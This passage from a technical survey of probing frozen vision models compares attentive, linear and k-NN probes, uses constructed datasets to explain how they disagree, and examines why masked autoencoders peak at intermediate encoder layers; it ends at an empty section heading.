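Instead of a fixed pooling rule, an attentive probe learns from the labels how much weight to give each token. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares many designs and proposes a simple one. It learns $M$ query vectors $u_1,\dots,u_M$ and computes, for each query,

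$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp(u_j^\top x_i)}{\sum_l \exp(u_j^\top x_l)}, \qquad p_j = V_j\sum_i \alpha_{ji}\,x_i.$$

The weight $\alpha_{ji}$ is how much token $i$ contributes to query $j$, and $V_j$ is a learned matrix. A linear classifier takes the concatenated $p_1,\dots,p_M$ as input. If all the queries are zero, every token gets the same weight and the probe reduces to mean pooling followed by linear maps.

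The probe in *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (2024) also has a key matrix that transforms each token before it is compared with the query. This brings the pooling to $2d^2+d$ weights, or about 1.2 million for $d = 768$. The key matrix is redundant, because $q^\top(W_K x) = (W_K^\top q)^\top x$ and the probe can learn $u = W_K^\top q$ directly. With 12 queries on a base-size MAE, the probe scored 75.1% both with the key matrix (1.95 million weights, including the classifier) and without it (1.36 million).

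The table gives ImageNet accuracy at the output of several frozen models. DiT learns to remove noise from images, and SimMIM is another masked-reconstruction model.

| Model | Linear probe | Attentive probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL | 32.7 | 57.0 | 24.3 |
| SimMIM, base | 51.5 | 65.1 | 13.6 |
| MAE, base | 67.7 | 75.6 | 7.9 |
| AIMv2, large | 84.8 | 85.9 | 1.1 |
| DINOv2, base | 83.2 | 84.0 | 0.8 |
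| DINO, base | 77.3 | 77.8 | 0.5 |

Models trained to predict patches gain most from an attentive probe, and models whose loss shapes a summary of the whole image gain little. *Context Autoencoder for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) had already reported this difference. The gains can be just as large for video. In *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), replacing average pooling with an attentive probe added about 17 points on one benchmark and 16 on another. That probe also contains a small nonlinear network, so attention may not account for the whole gain.

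For MAE, mean pooling scores 66.7%. Pooling with a single learned query, which adds 768 parameters and no matrix $V$, raises this to 71.7%, so choosing the right tokens matters a good deal. Adding a matrix $V$ to mean pooling, without attention, gives 68.0%. A linear map followed by a linear classifier can't express anything the classifier couldn't express alone, so the extra 1.3 points, a difference common between neighbouring layers, presumably come from how the probe was fitted.

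An attentive probe makes a layer sweep harder because it needs every token vector, not just the pooled one, so the experimenter must either store far more data or run the network during training. Its objective is also not convex, so two runs at the same layer can reach different solutions, and each layer needs several runs. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) keeps the work manageable by training all its probes at once, with 25 settings for each of four types: average-patch probes, CLS-token probes, and attentive probes with and without an extra nonlinear block. Using these probes at every layer would show whether a low score from mean pooling is due to poor features or to averaging that obscures good ones.

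## When nearest-neighbour and linear probes disagree

In a k-NN probe, the features that vary most have the most influence, whereas a linear probe learns from the labels which features to use. The two probes can therefore give the same layer very different scores and rank two layers in opposite orders. In published results for frozen image models, the linear probe scores about one point higher than k-NN for some models and more than thirty points higher for others. Three constructed datasets show how such gaps can arise.

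### Three constructed datasets

Each dataset has two classes and 100 labelled inputs per class. The k-NN probe uses Euclidean distance and a single neighbour, unless stated otherwise.

#### One large unrelated feature

Suppose a layer has two features. The first is $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. The second is unrelated to the label and spread evenly between $-10{,}000$ and $10{,}000$. A linear probe can put all its weight on the first feature and classify every input correctly. Logistic regression with a weak penalty finds this solution if it runs long enough.

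The k-NN probe hardly does better than guessing, with an expected accuracy of 50.1%. The 200 labelled inputs lie about 100 apart along the second feature, so the nearest one to a test input is typically about 50 away. If that neighbour belongs to the wrong class, the first feature adds only 4 to a squared distance of 2,500, raising the distance from 50 to 50.04. The class therefore affects which labelled input is nearest only when two are almost equally close.

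Standardising the features raises k-NN accuracy to 100%. The second feature has a standard deviation of about 5,774, so after rescaling it runs from $-1.73$ to $1.73$, while the first feature still keeps the classes 2 apart. The nearest labelled input of the right class is now about 0.02 away, and none of the wrong class is closer than 2.

Standardising works here only because the unrelated variation is confined to one feature. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new features are the sum and difference of the old ones, each divided by $\sqrt2$, and both have a standard deviation of about 4,082. Standardising then divides both by nearly the same number, so the neighbours stay essentially the same and k-NN accuracy stays near 50%. The linear probe still scores 100%, because it can subtract one feature from the other. Whitening, which standardises along the principal components of the data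 instead of the original features, brings k-NN accuracy back to 100%.

Single features dominated the similarities in the language models that Timkey and van Schijndel studied, so standardising should help with those models. It may help much less when the unrelated variation is spread over many correlated features.

#### Many small unrelated features

If the same class feature sits next to 500 unrelated features, each Gaussian with unit variance, standardising changes nothing because every feature already has the same scale. Whitening doesn't help either, because the features are uncorrelated.

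The squared distance between two inputs averages 1,000 if they are in the same class and 1,004 if they are not. For a given test input, the squared distances to the labelled inputs have a standard deviation of about 55, so a difference of 4 has little effect on which labelled input is nearest. The k-NN probe scores about 55% with one neighbour and 62% with twenty.

The linear probe also has a hard task, since it has to find one useful feature among 501 with only 200 labelled inputs. A least-squares probe is easier to analyse here than logistic regression. Let $n$ be the number of labelled inputs and $m$ the number of unrelated features, with $n < m$, and let $s = n/(m-n)$. Of all the weights that fit the labels exactly, take those with the smallest sum of squares. They give the class feature a weight of about $s/(1+s)$, and the unrelated features add noise with a standard deviation of about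 $\sqrt{s}/(1+s)$ to a test input's score. The signal is then $\sqrt{s}$ times the noise, which gives

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{n}{m-n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $n = 200$ and $m = 500$ this is 79%. Once $n$ exceeds $m$, only one set of weights fits the labels exactly. It puts all the weight on the class feature, and accuracy is 100%.

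| Labels per class | Linear probe (least squares) | k-NN, $k=1$ | k-NN, $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79% | 55% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 57% | 68% |

With ten times as many labels, the linear probe is perfect, but the k-NN probe has barely improved. A much larger $k$ would help, because averaging over many neighbours reveals a slight excess of the right class. With 1,000 labels per class and $k = 300$, k-NN accuracy is roughly 86%. A small $k$ that suits one layer can therefore be a poor choice for another.

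#### Two rings

In the last dataset, one class lies on a circle of radius 1 and the other on a concentric circle of radius 3. Each test input has labelled inputs of its own class nearby on the same circle, and the other circle is at least 2 away, so the k-NN probe scores 100%.

A linear probe fails on these concentric circles. Both classes have their mean at the centre, so logistic regression favours no direction and scores about 50%. Even the best straight line, which just touches the inner circle, puts only 39% of the outer circle on the correct side and classifies 70% of inputs correctly overall.

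### How two layers swap places

The rings and the dataset with one large unrelated feature could be the same inputs at two successive layers. Suppose the first layer holds the rings and the second computes two features from them. One is the input's distance from the centre minus 2, which is $-1$ on the inner circle and $+1$ on the outer one. The other is the input's angle, stretched to run from $-10{,}000$ to $10{,}000$, which is unrelated to the class. The second layer has lost no information, because one can recover the original position from these two features.

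| Layer | Linear probe | k-NN | k-NN, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Distance from centre and stretched angle | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Class feature with 500 unrelated ones | 79% | 55% | 55% |

From the first layer to the second, linear accuracy rises from 50% to 100% and k-NN accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Standardising removes the fall in k-NN accuracy, but with or without standardising, the two probes rank the rings and the layer with 500 unrelated features in opposite orders.

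The choice of distance can reverse these results again. k-NN usually uses cosine similarity, which divides each vector by its length and compares directions. On the rings, this puts both classes on the same circle, and accuracy drops to chance. With one large unrelated feature, cosine similarity instead raises accuracy, at least in exact arithmetic. The vectors all point almost straight up or down, leaning very slightly to the left or right depending on the class, so the nearest direction nearly always belongs to the correct class. But the similarities differ by only about one part in a hundred million, which is mostly too small to represent in single precision. A second unrelated feature of the same size would bring accuracy back to chance even in exact arithmetic.

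Few real layers have rings centred on the origin, but k-NN can outperform a linear probe without them. It does so with either distance in the earlier example where the label is whether two features are equal.

### Reversals between trained models

*MIM-Refiner* reports both probes on ImageNet for a range of frozen models. Two of them, data2vec 2.0 and I-JEPA, hide part of the image and predict the representations that a slowly updated copy of the network computes for it. I-JEPA predicts the copy's final layer, while data2vec 2.0 predicts an average over several layers. iBOT combines masked prediction with self-distillation. "Large" and "huge" refer to vision transformers with 24 and 32 layers.

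| Model | Linear probe | k-NN, last layer | k-NN, last four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, large | 77.5 | 60.6 | 63.3 |
| MAE, huge | 78.2 | 58.1 | 61.4 |
| data2vec 2.0, large | 78.2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| data2vec 2.0, huge | 80.4 | 48.0 | 52.2 |
| I-JEPA, huge | 79.3 | 71.6 | 72.3 |
| iBOT, large | 81.1 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

The huge data2vec model beats I-JEPA by 1.1 points with a linear probe but loses by 23.6 points with k-NN. Going from the large to the huge model raises the linear score of both MAE and data2vec but lowers their k-NN score.

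These comparisons somewhat favour the linear probe, because the DINOv2 protocol lets it use the last four layers, while the main k-NN figures use only the last layer. Masked-reconstruction models often have better k-NN features in earlier layers, as the next section describes. The last column of the table shows k-NN results using the same four layers. I-JEPA still leads data2vec by 20.1 points there, so the choice of layers explains little of the reversal.

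Pooling may explain more of the disagreement. The k-NN probe uses the CLS token, while the linear probe can also use the average of the patches. The original I-JEPA design has no CLS token, so its k-NN features presumably come from averaged patches. If data2vec's CLS token summarises the image poorly, the comparison with I-JEPA partly reflects the difference between using a CLS token and using an average.

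Changing the pooling can reverse a ranking even when the classifier stays the same. In one experiment, *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* compares ways of choosing which patches to hide when training a small vision transformer. Linear probes on the patch average scored 35.9% with a structured noise pattern and 32.3% with uniformly random masks, but linear probes on the CLS token scored 18.4% and 28.8%, respectively.

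The number of neighbours can't explain data2vec's low k-NN score, because *MIM-Refiner* tunes $k$ for MAE and data2vec, which do better with more neighbours than the default $k=10$. Feature scale might well contribute, since the paper describes its k-NN probe as using cosine similarity but doesn't mention standardisation. Running k-NN on data2vec's averaged patch features, with and without standardisation, would show how much of the 20-point gap remains.

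#### What further training changed

*MIM-Refiner* takes a pretrained masked image model and trains it for another 20 to 30 epochs with contrastive losses attached to its later layers. For the huge data2vec model, this raised linear accuracy from 80.4% to 84.7% and k-NN accuracy from 48.0% to 82.3%.

The silhouette score, which measures whether inputs lie closer to their own class than to the nearest other class, also rose, from $-10.8$ to $34.5$ on a scale from $-100$ to $100$. Before the extra training, the typical image was no closer to its own class than to a neighbouring one, even though a linear probe could correctly classify four images in five. This resembles the constructed layers with unrelated features, where the class is easy to find along the right direction but contributes little to overall distance. The comparison is loose because the silhouette score describes the last layer's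 CLS token, and the linear probe may have used more than that.

#### Smaller differences between similar networks

Reversals also occur between networks with the same architecture and training task. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained MAE models by starting with four layers and repeatedly adding copies of existing ones. They compared networks grown under several rules for choosing which layers to copy with one that had its full depth from the start.

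| MAE with 32 layers | Linear probe | k-NN |
|---|---|---|
| Full depth from the start | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| Copying the last layers | 66.1 | 38.0 |
| Copying the central layers | 68.1 | 34.6 |

Copying the central layers gives the best linear score and the worst k-NN score of the three. Rerunning the linear probes changed their scores by only about 0.1 points, and the k-NN probe has no randomness, so probe noise doesn't explain the reversal. Repeating the pretraining might change the scores more. The probes again use different inputs, since k-NN uses only the CLS token and the linear probe also uses the average patch.

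In the same study, DINOv3 trained at full depth scored 83.4% with the linear probe and 82.2% with k-NN, a gap of 1.2 points. The gap for the 32-layer MAE was about 30 points, and both models had the same mismatch in pooling.

#### Linear against attentive probes

Changing how a probe combines tokens can also reverse rankings. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* compares linear and attentive probes on the final layers of several frozen models. Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy with the linear probe, then with the attentive probe.

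| Model | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 49.8 / 66.4 | 67.2 / 76.0 | 75.5 / 79.5 |
| data2vec 2.0 | 41.7 / 62.2 | 62.2 / 73.7 | 72.7 / 80.0 |
| I-JEPA | 52.4 / 61.9 | 67.0 / 72.4 | 68.4 / 72.3 |

Among the small models, I-JEPA beats MAE by 2.6 points with a linear probe but loses by 4.5 with an attentive one. The same happens on iNaturalist, a dataset of photographs labelled by species, where I-JEPA leads 26.8% to 26.2% with the linear probe and trails 48.4% to 57.5% with the attentive one. At the two larger sizes, MAE leads I-JEPA with both probes, but the ranking of other pairs still depends on the probe. The base data2vec model trails I-JEPA by 4.8 points with a linear probe and leads by 1.3 with an attentive one. The large data2vec model trails MAE by 2.8 points with a linear probe and leads by 0.5 with an attentive one.

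The small MAE trained for 800 epochs and the small I-JEPA for 600. This difference may affect which network is better overall, but it can't explain why their order depends on the probe, because both probes ran on the same two networks. The natural explanation is that averaging MAE's patches hides more of the useful information than averaging I-JEPA's. But the attentive probe also contains a nonlinear block, and these figures don't separate its effect from that of attention.

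Even two linear probes can disagree. In this table the large MAE beats the large data2vec model, 75.5% to 72.7%, but in *MIM-Refiner* data2vec wins, 78.2% to 77.5%. The first comparison uses the final layer and takes the higher score from the patch average or the CLS token, while the second allows four layers. The extra layers are an obvious possible cause of the reversal, but the two papers may have used different checkpoints.

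### Near-perfect agreement across 26 models

These reversals contrast with the results of *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott et al., 2024), which evaluated 26 self-supervised models, all trained on ImageNet, with one set of hyperparameters for each type of evaluation. With standardised features, the linear and k-NN probes ranked the models almost identically on ImageNet, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. The two probes also predicted the models' rankings on eleven other datasets about equally well, with average correlations of 0.85 and 0.84.

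Some evaluations agree less closely. When Marks and colleagues trained the whole network on ImageNet labels instead of freezing it, the resulting ranking had an average correlation of only 0.79 with the rankings from the other methods.

#### The effect of standardising

Marks and colleagues ran both probes with and without standardised features. To standardise them, they used batch normalisation before the linear classifier, and for k-NN they rescaled each feature with the training data's mean and standard deviation. Accuracy rose a lot for some models, especially those trained by masked prediction, but hardly changed for others and stayed the same for DINO. Among the models that gained most were MaskFeat, which predicts summaries of the edges in hidden patches, and SimSiam, which learns to match two views of an image without pushing other images apart.

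Standardising should improve the k-NN probe's score if a few features vary far more than the rest, as in the first constructed dataset. Any gain for the linear probe probably comes from the fitting problem described in the previous section, since a linear classifier can undo any rescaling by changing its weights. Standardising can therefore bring the two probes' scores closer by improving either one.

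DINO's result is informative as well. If standardising changes neither score, unequal feature scales are not the reason for whatever gap remains between them.

#### How both findings can be true

Spearman correlation compares rankings and ignores the scores themselves. If no two models tie, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks under the two probes. With 26 models, the denominator is 17,550. Suppose the models form 13 neighbouring pairs and the two models in every pair swap places. Each $d_i$ is then 1 or $-1$, their squares add up to 26, and $\rho$ is still 0.991. Alternatively, one model could drop five places while the five it passes move up by one, which gives 0.990. A correlation of 0.99 therefore leaves room for one sizeable reversal or many small ones.

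The correlation also does not measure the gap between the two probes. If k-NN scored exactly 30 points below the linear probe for every model, $\rho$ would still be 1.

*MIM-Refiner* lists linear-probe and k-NN scores for eleven large models trained only on ImageNet. It doesn't mention standardising the k-NN features. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.91, yet data2vec 2.0's two scores differ by 26.4 points, and it falls from fourth-worst under the linear probe to worst under k-NN. This one model doesn't lower the correlation much because the other models' scores cover such a wide range.

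The 26 models also leave out some of the cases where the probes disagree most. They are ResNet-50s and base-size vision transformers, while the largest gaps in *MIM-Refiner* are for a huge transformer, and data2vec's gap grows with model size.

Marks and colleagues compared models at their output, and those models were trained in very different ways, so the result may not carry over to layers of one network. Neighbouring layers are much more alike, and near the peak their scores may differ by only a point or two. If the two probes rank the best two layers of a 12-layer network in opposite order but agree on the rest, $\rho$ is still 0.993, even though the peak layer is different. Choosing a layer from a sweep requires agreement at the top of the ranking, and a correlation over all layers is a poor test of that.

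### Running both probes at every layer

The most direct way to find out whether the two probes peak at the same layer is to run both at every layer of one network. Few published sweeps seem to do this. Studies often run k-NN at every layer, because it needs no training, but run the linear probe only at the output.

*Teaching Matters* (2022) ran k-NN at every layer of 20 vision transformers but fitted linear probes only at the last layer, except for BEiT, a masked model that predicts discrete codes for the hidden patches. For BEiT, it fitted the linear probe at layer 8, which had the best k-NN result. This is a sensible way to save computation, but it assumes that the linear probe would also do best at that layer.

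Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues ran both probes at every layer of MAE and DINOv3 networks. They mainly found that networks grown during training have better features in the middle layers than networks trained at full depth, often by a wider margin than at the output. In the 24-layer MAE that grew by copying its last layers, classification accuracy came close to its final value at around layers 16 to 18, while the full-depth MAE kept improving, mainly in its later layers. In their main discussion, they compare networks with each other but do not say whether the k-NN and linear curves of one network peak at the same layer.

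It is therefore still unclear how often k-NN and linear probes peak at the same layer, and there are reasons to expect that they sometimes don't. In DINOv3, for example, a few very large features grow with depth, and these affect distances more than they affect a well-fitted linear probe. Standardising the features would then help k-NN most at the late layers, so even k-NN alone could peak at different layers with and without standardisation.

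Running both probes on one network is better than comparing curves from separate papers, because tokens and labels usually differ between papers too. *Teaching Matters* reports that DINO's k-NN accuracy on ImageNet is highest at the last of its 12 layers. *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2024) instead used k-NN to classify individual patches as road, sky, car and so on. In that test, DINO improved slowly up to layer 8, levelled off and dropped slightly in the last two layers. Both papers used k-NN, so the type of probe can't explain the difference.

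Such mismatches are easy to miss in current evaluations. For the small vision transformer, De Plaen and colleagues use a linear probe that reads the last four layers. Their k-NN probe uses cosine similarity and an unweighted vote, and they report the better result of $k=10$ and $k=20$, but they don't mention standardisation or which layer this probe reads. This matters little when they compare training methods using one probe at a time, but subtracting one probe's score from the other's would combine the effects of several differences in setup.

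A fair comparison gives both probes the same vector from each layer and the same labelled inputs, and tunes both on the same validation inputs. The k-NN probe should run once on the original features and once on standardised ones. Its number of neighbours needs tuning at each layer, for the same reason as the linear probe's penalty. If the curves still disagree, the way they differ suggests what to check next.

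| Pattern | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN is far below linear, and standardising closes most of the gap | A few features with very large variance or a large shared value | List the features that contribute most to the distances at each layer |
| Standardising does little, but whitening helps | Large unrelated variation spread over correlated features | Remove the top principal components one at a time and rerun k-NN |
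| Neither standardising nor whitening helps k-NN | Many unrelated features, or too few neighbours or labels | Try a larger $k$ and more labels. Also run k-NN on the linear probe's class scores, using labelled inputs that the linear probe did not train on |
| k-NN is above linear | Classes made up of several clusters or curved shapes, or a linear probe that did not fit properly | Fit the linear probe for longer with a wider range of penalties, then try a small nonlinear probe |
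| k-NN drops sharply at one layer and linear doesn't | A change in normalisation, or hubs | Check where the software applies the final normalisation, and count how often each labelled input appears as a neighbour |
| Two models change order between probes | The probes read different layers or tokens | Give both probes the same single-layer vector |
| Attentive is far above linear | Information about the label in a few tokens, or in a nonlinear form | Compare the CLS token, the patch average and an attentive probe without a nonlinear block |
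| The peaks are a layer or two apart and the scores there are close | Chance, or a genuinely flat top | Repeat both sweeps with other labelled subsets |

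## Models trained to rebuild their input: why the best layer lies inside the encoder

A network trained to reconstruct images often has its best features some way before its last layer. The usual explanation is that the last layers prepare to produce pixels, which makes their features less suited to recognising objects. Most of the evidence comes from the masked autoencoder and similar models. Some of it only describes trained models, and some comes from experiments that changed their training.

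### The masked autoencoder

He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, introduced the design. It consists of an encoder, which users keep, and a decoder, which exists only for training. One training step works like this:

1. Cut a 224-pixel image into 196 patches and choose 147 of them (75%) at random to hide.
2. Run the encoder, a vision transformer, on the 49 visible patches only.
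3. Put a copy of one learned vector, the mask token, in the place of every hidden patch. Add position information to all 196 tokens and run the decoder on them.
4. Compare the decoder's pixels with the real ones in the hidden patches, and adjust both networks to reduce the squared error.

Skipping the hidden patches makes a large encoder practical. The decoder processes all 196 tokens, so it is kept small. By default it has 8 layers of width 512 and needs about 9% as much computation per token as the 24-layer large encoder. To probe the model, experimenters discard the decoder and give the encoder the whole image.

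Hiding most of the image stops the model from filling gaps by extending lines and textures from neighbouring patches. For the large model, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 54.6% at the lowest masking ratio to 73.5% with 75% of the image masked.

### What a pixel loss rewards

Squared error on pixels favours features that account for a lot of pixel variance, whether or not they separate classes. A linear autoencoder, the simplest case, compresses each input to $k$ numbers and expands them again. The best one keeps the $k$ directions with the most variance, which are the first $k$ principal components. Suppose images differ in two independent features: brightness, with a variance of 100, and a feature that separates cats from dogs, with a variance of 1. With $k = 1$, keeping brightness leaves an error of 1 and keeping the class feature leaves an error of 100, so the best code contains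 nothing about the class.

Something like this probably happened in the AlexNet autoencoder from the first section, whose last convolutional layer was less useful than one with random weights. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) reports a similar effect over training time in a convolutional network and a vision transformer trained to reconstruct unmasked images. Linear-probe accuracy peaked and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving on training and validation images.

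Hiding patches encourages a network to represent "dog" somewhere in its layers, because a hidden ear is easier to predict once the visible patches are identified as part of a dog. The loss still measures pixel error, however, and reducing it doesn't guarantee better features. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) varied the number of encoder and decoder layers in masked autoencoders on CIFAR-10. More layers in either part lowered the reconstruction error, but a lower error did not always go with higher linear-probe accuracy.

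### How the encoder's last layers could become part of the decoder

Kaiming He and colleagues suggested that the last several layers of an autoencoder are specialised for reconstruction. *MIM-Refiner* uses the same idea to explain why the best layer lies inside the encoder.

To predict a hidden patch, the model must first infer what the image shows and then convert that into colours and edges at a particular position. A large enough decoder can do the whole conversion. If the decoder is too small, training can lower the loss further by making the encoder's last layers start the conversion. Their residual stream then carries more local detail, which varies a lot among images of the same class. This variation should hurt a k-NN probe more than a linear one.

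If this explanation is right, the problem should get worse as the encoder gets larger, since the decoder usually stays the same size. A transformer layer of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ weights, so the default decoder, with 8 layers of width 512, has about $8 \times 12 \times 512^2 \approx 25$ million weights.

| MAE encoder | Layers | Width | Encoder weights | Decoder weights relative to the encoder's |
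|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12 | 768 | 85 million | 30% |
| Large | 24 | 1,024 | 302 million | 8% |
| Huge | 32 | 1,280 | 629 million | 4% |

### Image GPT, a model with no decoder

In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (2020), Chen, Radford and colleagues trained the GPT-2 architecture to predict each pixel of an image from the ones before it. They shrank the images, replaced every colour with one from a palette of 512, and read the pixels row by row. At the smallest size, 32 by 32 pixels, each image became a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Their main model, iGPT-L, has 48 layers and 1.4 billion parameters.

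iGPT-L has no separate decoder, so the same stack of layers has to encode the image and predict the pixels. If reconstruction makes features less useful, the effect should be easy to see in this model. Chen and colleagues fitted linear probes throughout the network on three sets of labelled photographs. On all three, accuracy rose until around the middle of the network and then declined. On CIFAR-10, the best layer scored 96.3% and the final layer scored 2.4 points lower, which is about 65% more errors. OpenAI's *Image GPT*, a shorter account of the same work, describes the curve as a sharp rise followed by a mild decline.

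The researchers suggest that each position first gathers information from its surroundings, and that later layers use this information to predict the next pixel. At the end of the network, a token's vector only has to give the probabilities of 512 colours for one pixel, so an average of these vectors probably contains more information about the image's colours than about its objects.

This curve avoids some of the measurement problems described earlier, because every layer has the same width and the same normalisation before probing, and the researchers fitted the probes with the L-BFGS solver. But the probes measured only object recognition. Their accuracy falls over the second half of the network, and the claim that those layers work on predicting the next pixel instead is an interpretation.

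Better pixel prediction went with better features in image GPT. As the validation loss fell during training, probe accuracy rose, and larger models did better on both. So a pixel loss can keep improving a network's features for a long time, even if the best ones are in the middle layers. When Chen and colleagues hid 15% of the pixels and trained the model to predict them, accuracy was lower at every layer, and the best layer's ImageNet score fell by 6 points.

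### Depth curves of masked models

*MIM-Refiner* measured k-NN accuracy after every layer of MAE, data2vec 2.0, CrossMAE (a variant of MAE with a different decoder) and dBOT, which predicts the features of an already trained network. In the larger versions of all four, accuracy fell towards the end of the encoder.

The researchers also fitted linear probes that label every part of a photograph, as wall or sky for example, and the scores followed the same pattern as the k-NN probe's. The k-NN probe used the CLS token, which MAE's loss never uses directly, but these linear probes need features from the patches. A decline in the CLS token alone is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

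*MIM-Refiner* places the peak in the middle blocks, though its later experiments suggest a position somewhat past the middle, at least for data2vec. The researchers added extra training losses to the last layers of data2vec models and report that the best settings included the layers with the best features. In the 24-layer model, losses on the last 8 layers were enough, and extending them to four earlier layers brought no improvement. The 32-layer model did best with losses on the last 12 layers. These results would put the peaks after layer 16 of 24 and after layer 20 of 32.

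#### Comparing recognition with reconstruction

To find out what the late layers do instead, the researchers froze MAE and trained a new two-layer decoder on the output of every layer for 20 epochs. This gave a reconstruction loss $R_\ell$ to set beside the k-NN accuracy $A_\ell$ at each layer $\ell$. They then compared how much each layer improved on the one before, scaled by the largest improvement at any layer:

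$$a_\ell = \frac{A_\ell - A_{\ell-1}}{\max_j\,(A_j - A_{j-1})}, \qquad r_\ell = \frac{R_{\ell-1} - R_\ell}{\max_j\,(R_{j-1} - R_j)}.$$

| Part of the encoder | k-NN accuracy | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Improves | Improves |
| Middle | Improves sharply | Improves slightly |
| Late | Falls | Improves faster again |

The new decoders are also probes, since they measure how much information about the hidden pixels a small network can use, just as the k-NN probe does for the class. In the late layers, the hidden pixels become easier to read while the class becomes harder to read, as the explanation predicts.

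This evidence is still a correlation across the layers of finished networks. The last layers feed the decoder, so they should help with reconstruction whatever causes the fall in k-NN accuracy. The middle layers are more informative because recognition improves a great deal there with little change in reconstruction, so the two don't simply follow depth together. The small size of the new decoders may exaggerate the improvement in reconstruction at the last layers. They had two layers, while MAE's own has eight, and a weaker decoder gains more when the encoder does part of the reconstruction.

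#### Larger models decline more

The drop in the later layers is steepest in the large and huge models, which may explain why the huge MAE has a lower k-NN score at the output than the large one, as the previous section showed. An MAE with 2 billion parameters scores 67.1%, higher than both, so scores don't keep falling as models grow. That model has 24 layers, like the large one, while the huge model has 32. Perhaps the number of layers matters more than the number of weights, but a few models that also differ in patch size are not enough to tell.

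Features can also become much less usable after the best layer in a deeper encoder. If extracting the scene's content takes a roughly fixed number of layers, a 12-layer encoder may barely finish by its last layer, while a 32-layer encoder has many layers left for reconstructing pixels.

### Twelve-layer models mostly level off

*Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* ran k-NN probes at every layer of small and base vision transformers, both with 12 layers. It compared MAE, CrossMAE, data2vec 2.0, I-JEPA and a new method called Bootleg. The five methods score nearly the same up to about layer 9, except that the base data2vec model is ahead of the others until it peaks at layer 7.

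In the last few layers, the scores of MAE, CrossMAE and I-JEPA level off and data2vec's declines, while Bootleg's keeps rising, to 64% in the small model and 72% in the base one. Bootleg's last layer scores about 15 points above I-JEPA's best layer and 25 points above the best layer of MAE or CrossMAE. Choosing a better layer of MAE would therefore close very little of its gap with Bootleg.

The paper also describes MAE, CrossMAE and I-JEPA as peaking before the output and losing accuracy at the final layer. Part of that loss comes from reading the features after the final normalisation, where the average of the patches scores noticeably lower than just before it for all five methods. Accuracy therefore levels off in a sweep that stops at layer 12, but drops if the sweep also includes the normalised output.

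A plateau in small models fits the size effect. The decoder is large relative to a 12-layer encoder, so the encoder's last layers need to do less of the reconstruction, and what they do may not make the class much harder to predict from their features. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) reports even less sign of a decline. In its 12-layer MAE, clusters of images from the same class appeared at around layers 9 and 10 and separated further in later layers.

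Features don't always become less usable in the last layers of a deep encoder, however. In the 24-layer MAE that Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained at full depth, they kept improving, mainly in the later layers. The model's width, training length and decoder may all matter, so testing each layer of a particular masked model is a more reliable way to find the best one than inferring it from the number of layers.

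The architecture doesn't explain the plateau, because Bootleg uses the same kind of encoder, trained on the same images, and its features keep improving through the last layers. The difference must come from the training, but these five methods differ in too many ways to show which part of it is responsible.

### Changing the decoder

He and colleagues trained the large MAE with decoders of different depths and tested the encoder's output each time. Accuracies are in percent.

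| Decoder layers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 65.5 | 70.0 | 71.9 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| Fine-tuning the whole encoder | 84.8 | 84.9 | 84.9 | 84.9 | 84.4 |

This is the most direct test of the proposed mechanism, because the researchers changed only the size of the decoder. Going from one decoder layer to eight raised accuracy with frozen features by 8 points, and widening the decoder from 128 to 512 features raised it from 69.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning accuracy hardly changed, as expected if a shallow decoder mainly affects the last few encoder layers, because fine-tuning can repair those layers.

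He and colleagues probed only the encoder's output, so a deeper decoder might have improved every layer instead of just freeing the last ones from reconstruction. Depth curves for the one-layer and eight-layer decoders would distinguish the two possibilities. If the deeper decoder only frees the last layers, the curves should be close through the middle of the encoder and differ at the end.

In another experiment, He and colleagues moved the mask tokens into the encoder, which then processed hidden and visible positions together. Linear-probe accuracy dropped from 73.5% to 59.6%. They attribute this to the mismatch between training, where most tokens are mask tokens, and use, where none are. But an encoder with mask tokens can also start reconstructing the hidden patches itself, which could also contribute to the drop.

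#### A deeper decoder does not always remove the decline

Adding decoder layers eventually stops helping: the 12-layer decoder did no better than the 8-layer one. *MIM-Refiner* cites this comparison as a sign that larger decoders can lower performance, although the difference is only 0.2 points for the linear probe.

CrossMAE is a stronger challenge to the idea that decoder size is the whole explanation. It works well with a deeper decoder, yet *MIM-Refiner* finds that its features still get worse in the later encoder layers. CrossMAE's decoder also receives a learned weighted average of all the encoder's layers, so pixel detail from early layers can reach it without passing through the last one, which should have left the late layers freer to specialise in something else.

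One possible reason is that CrossMAE's masked patches attend to the visible patches but not to each other. The decoder therefore can't make neighbouring predictions consistent, so the encoder may have to supply more of the information needed for reconstruction. No experiment here tests this. For now, decoder size looks like one cause of weak final features, but probably not the only one.

### Retraining the last layers

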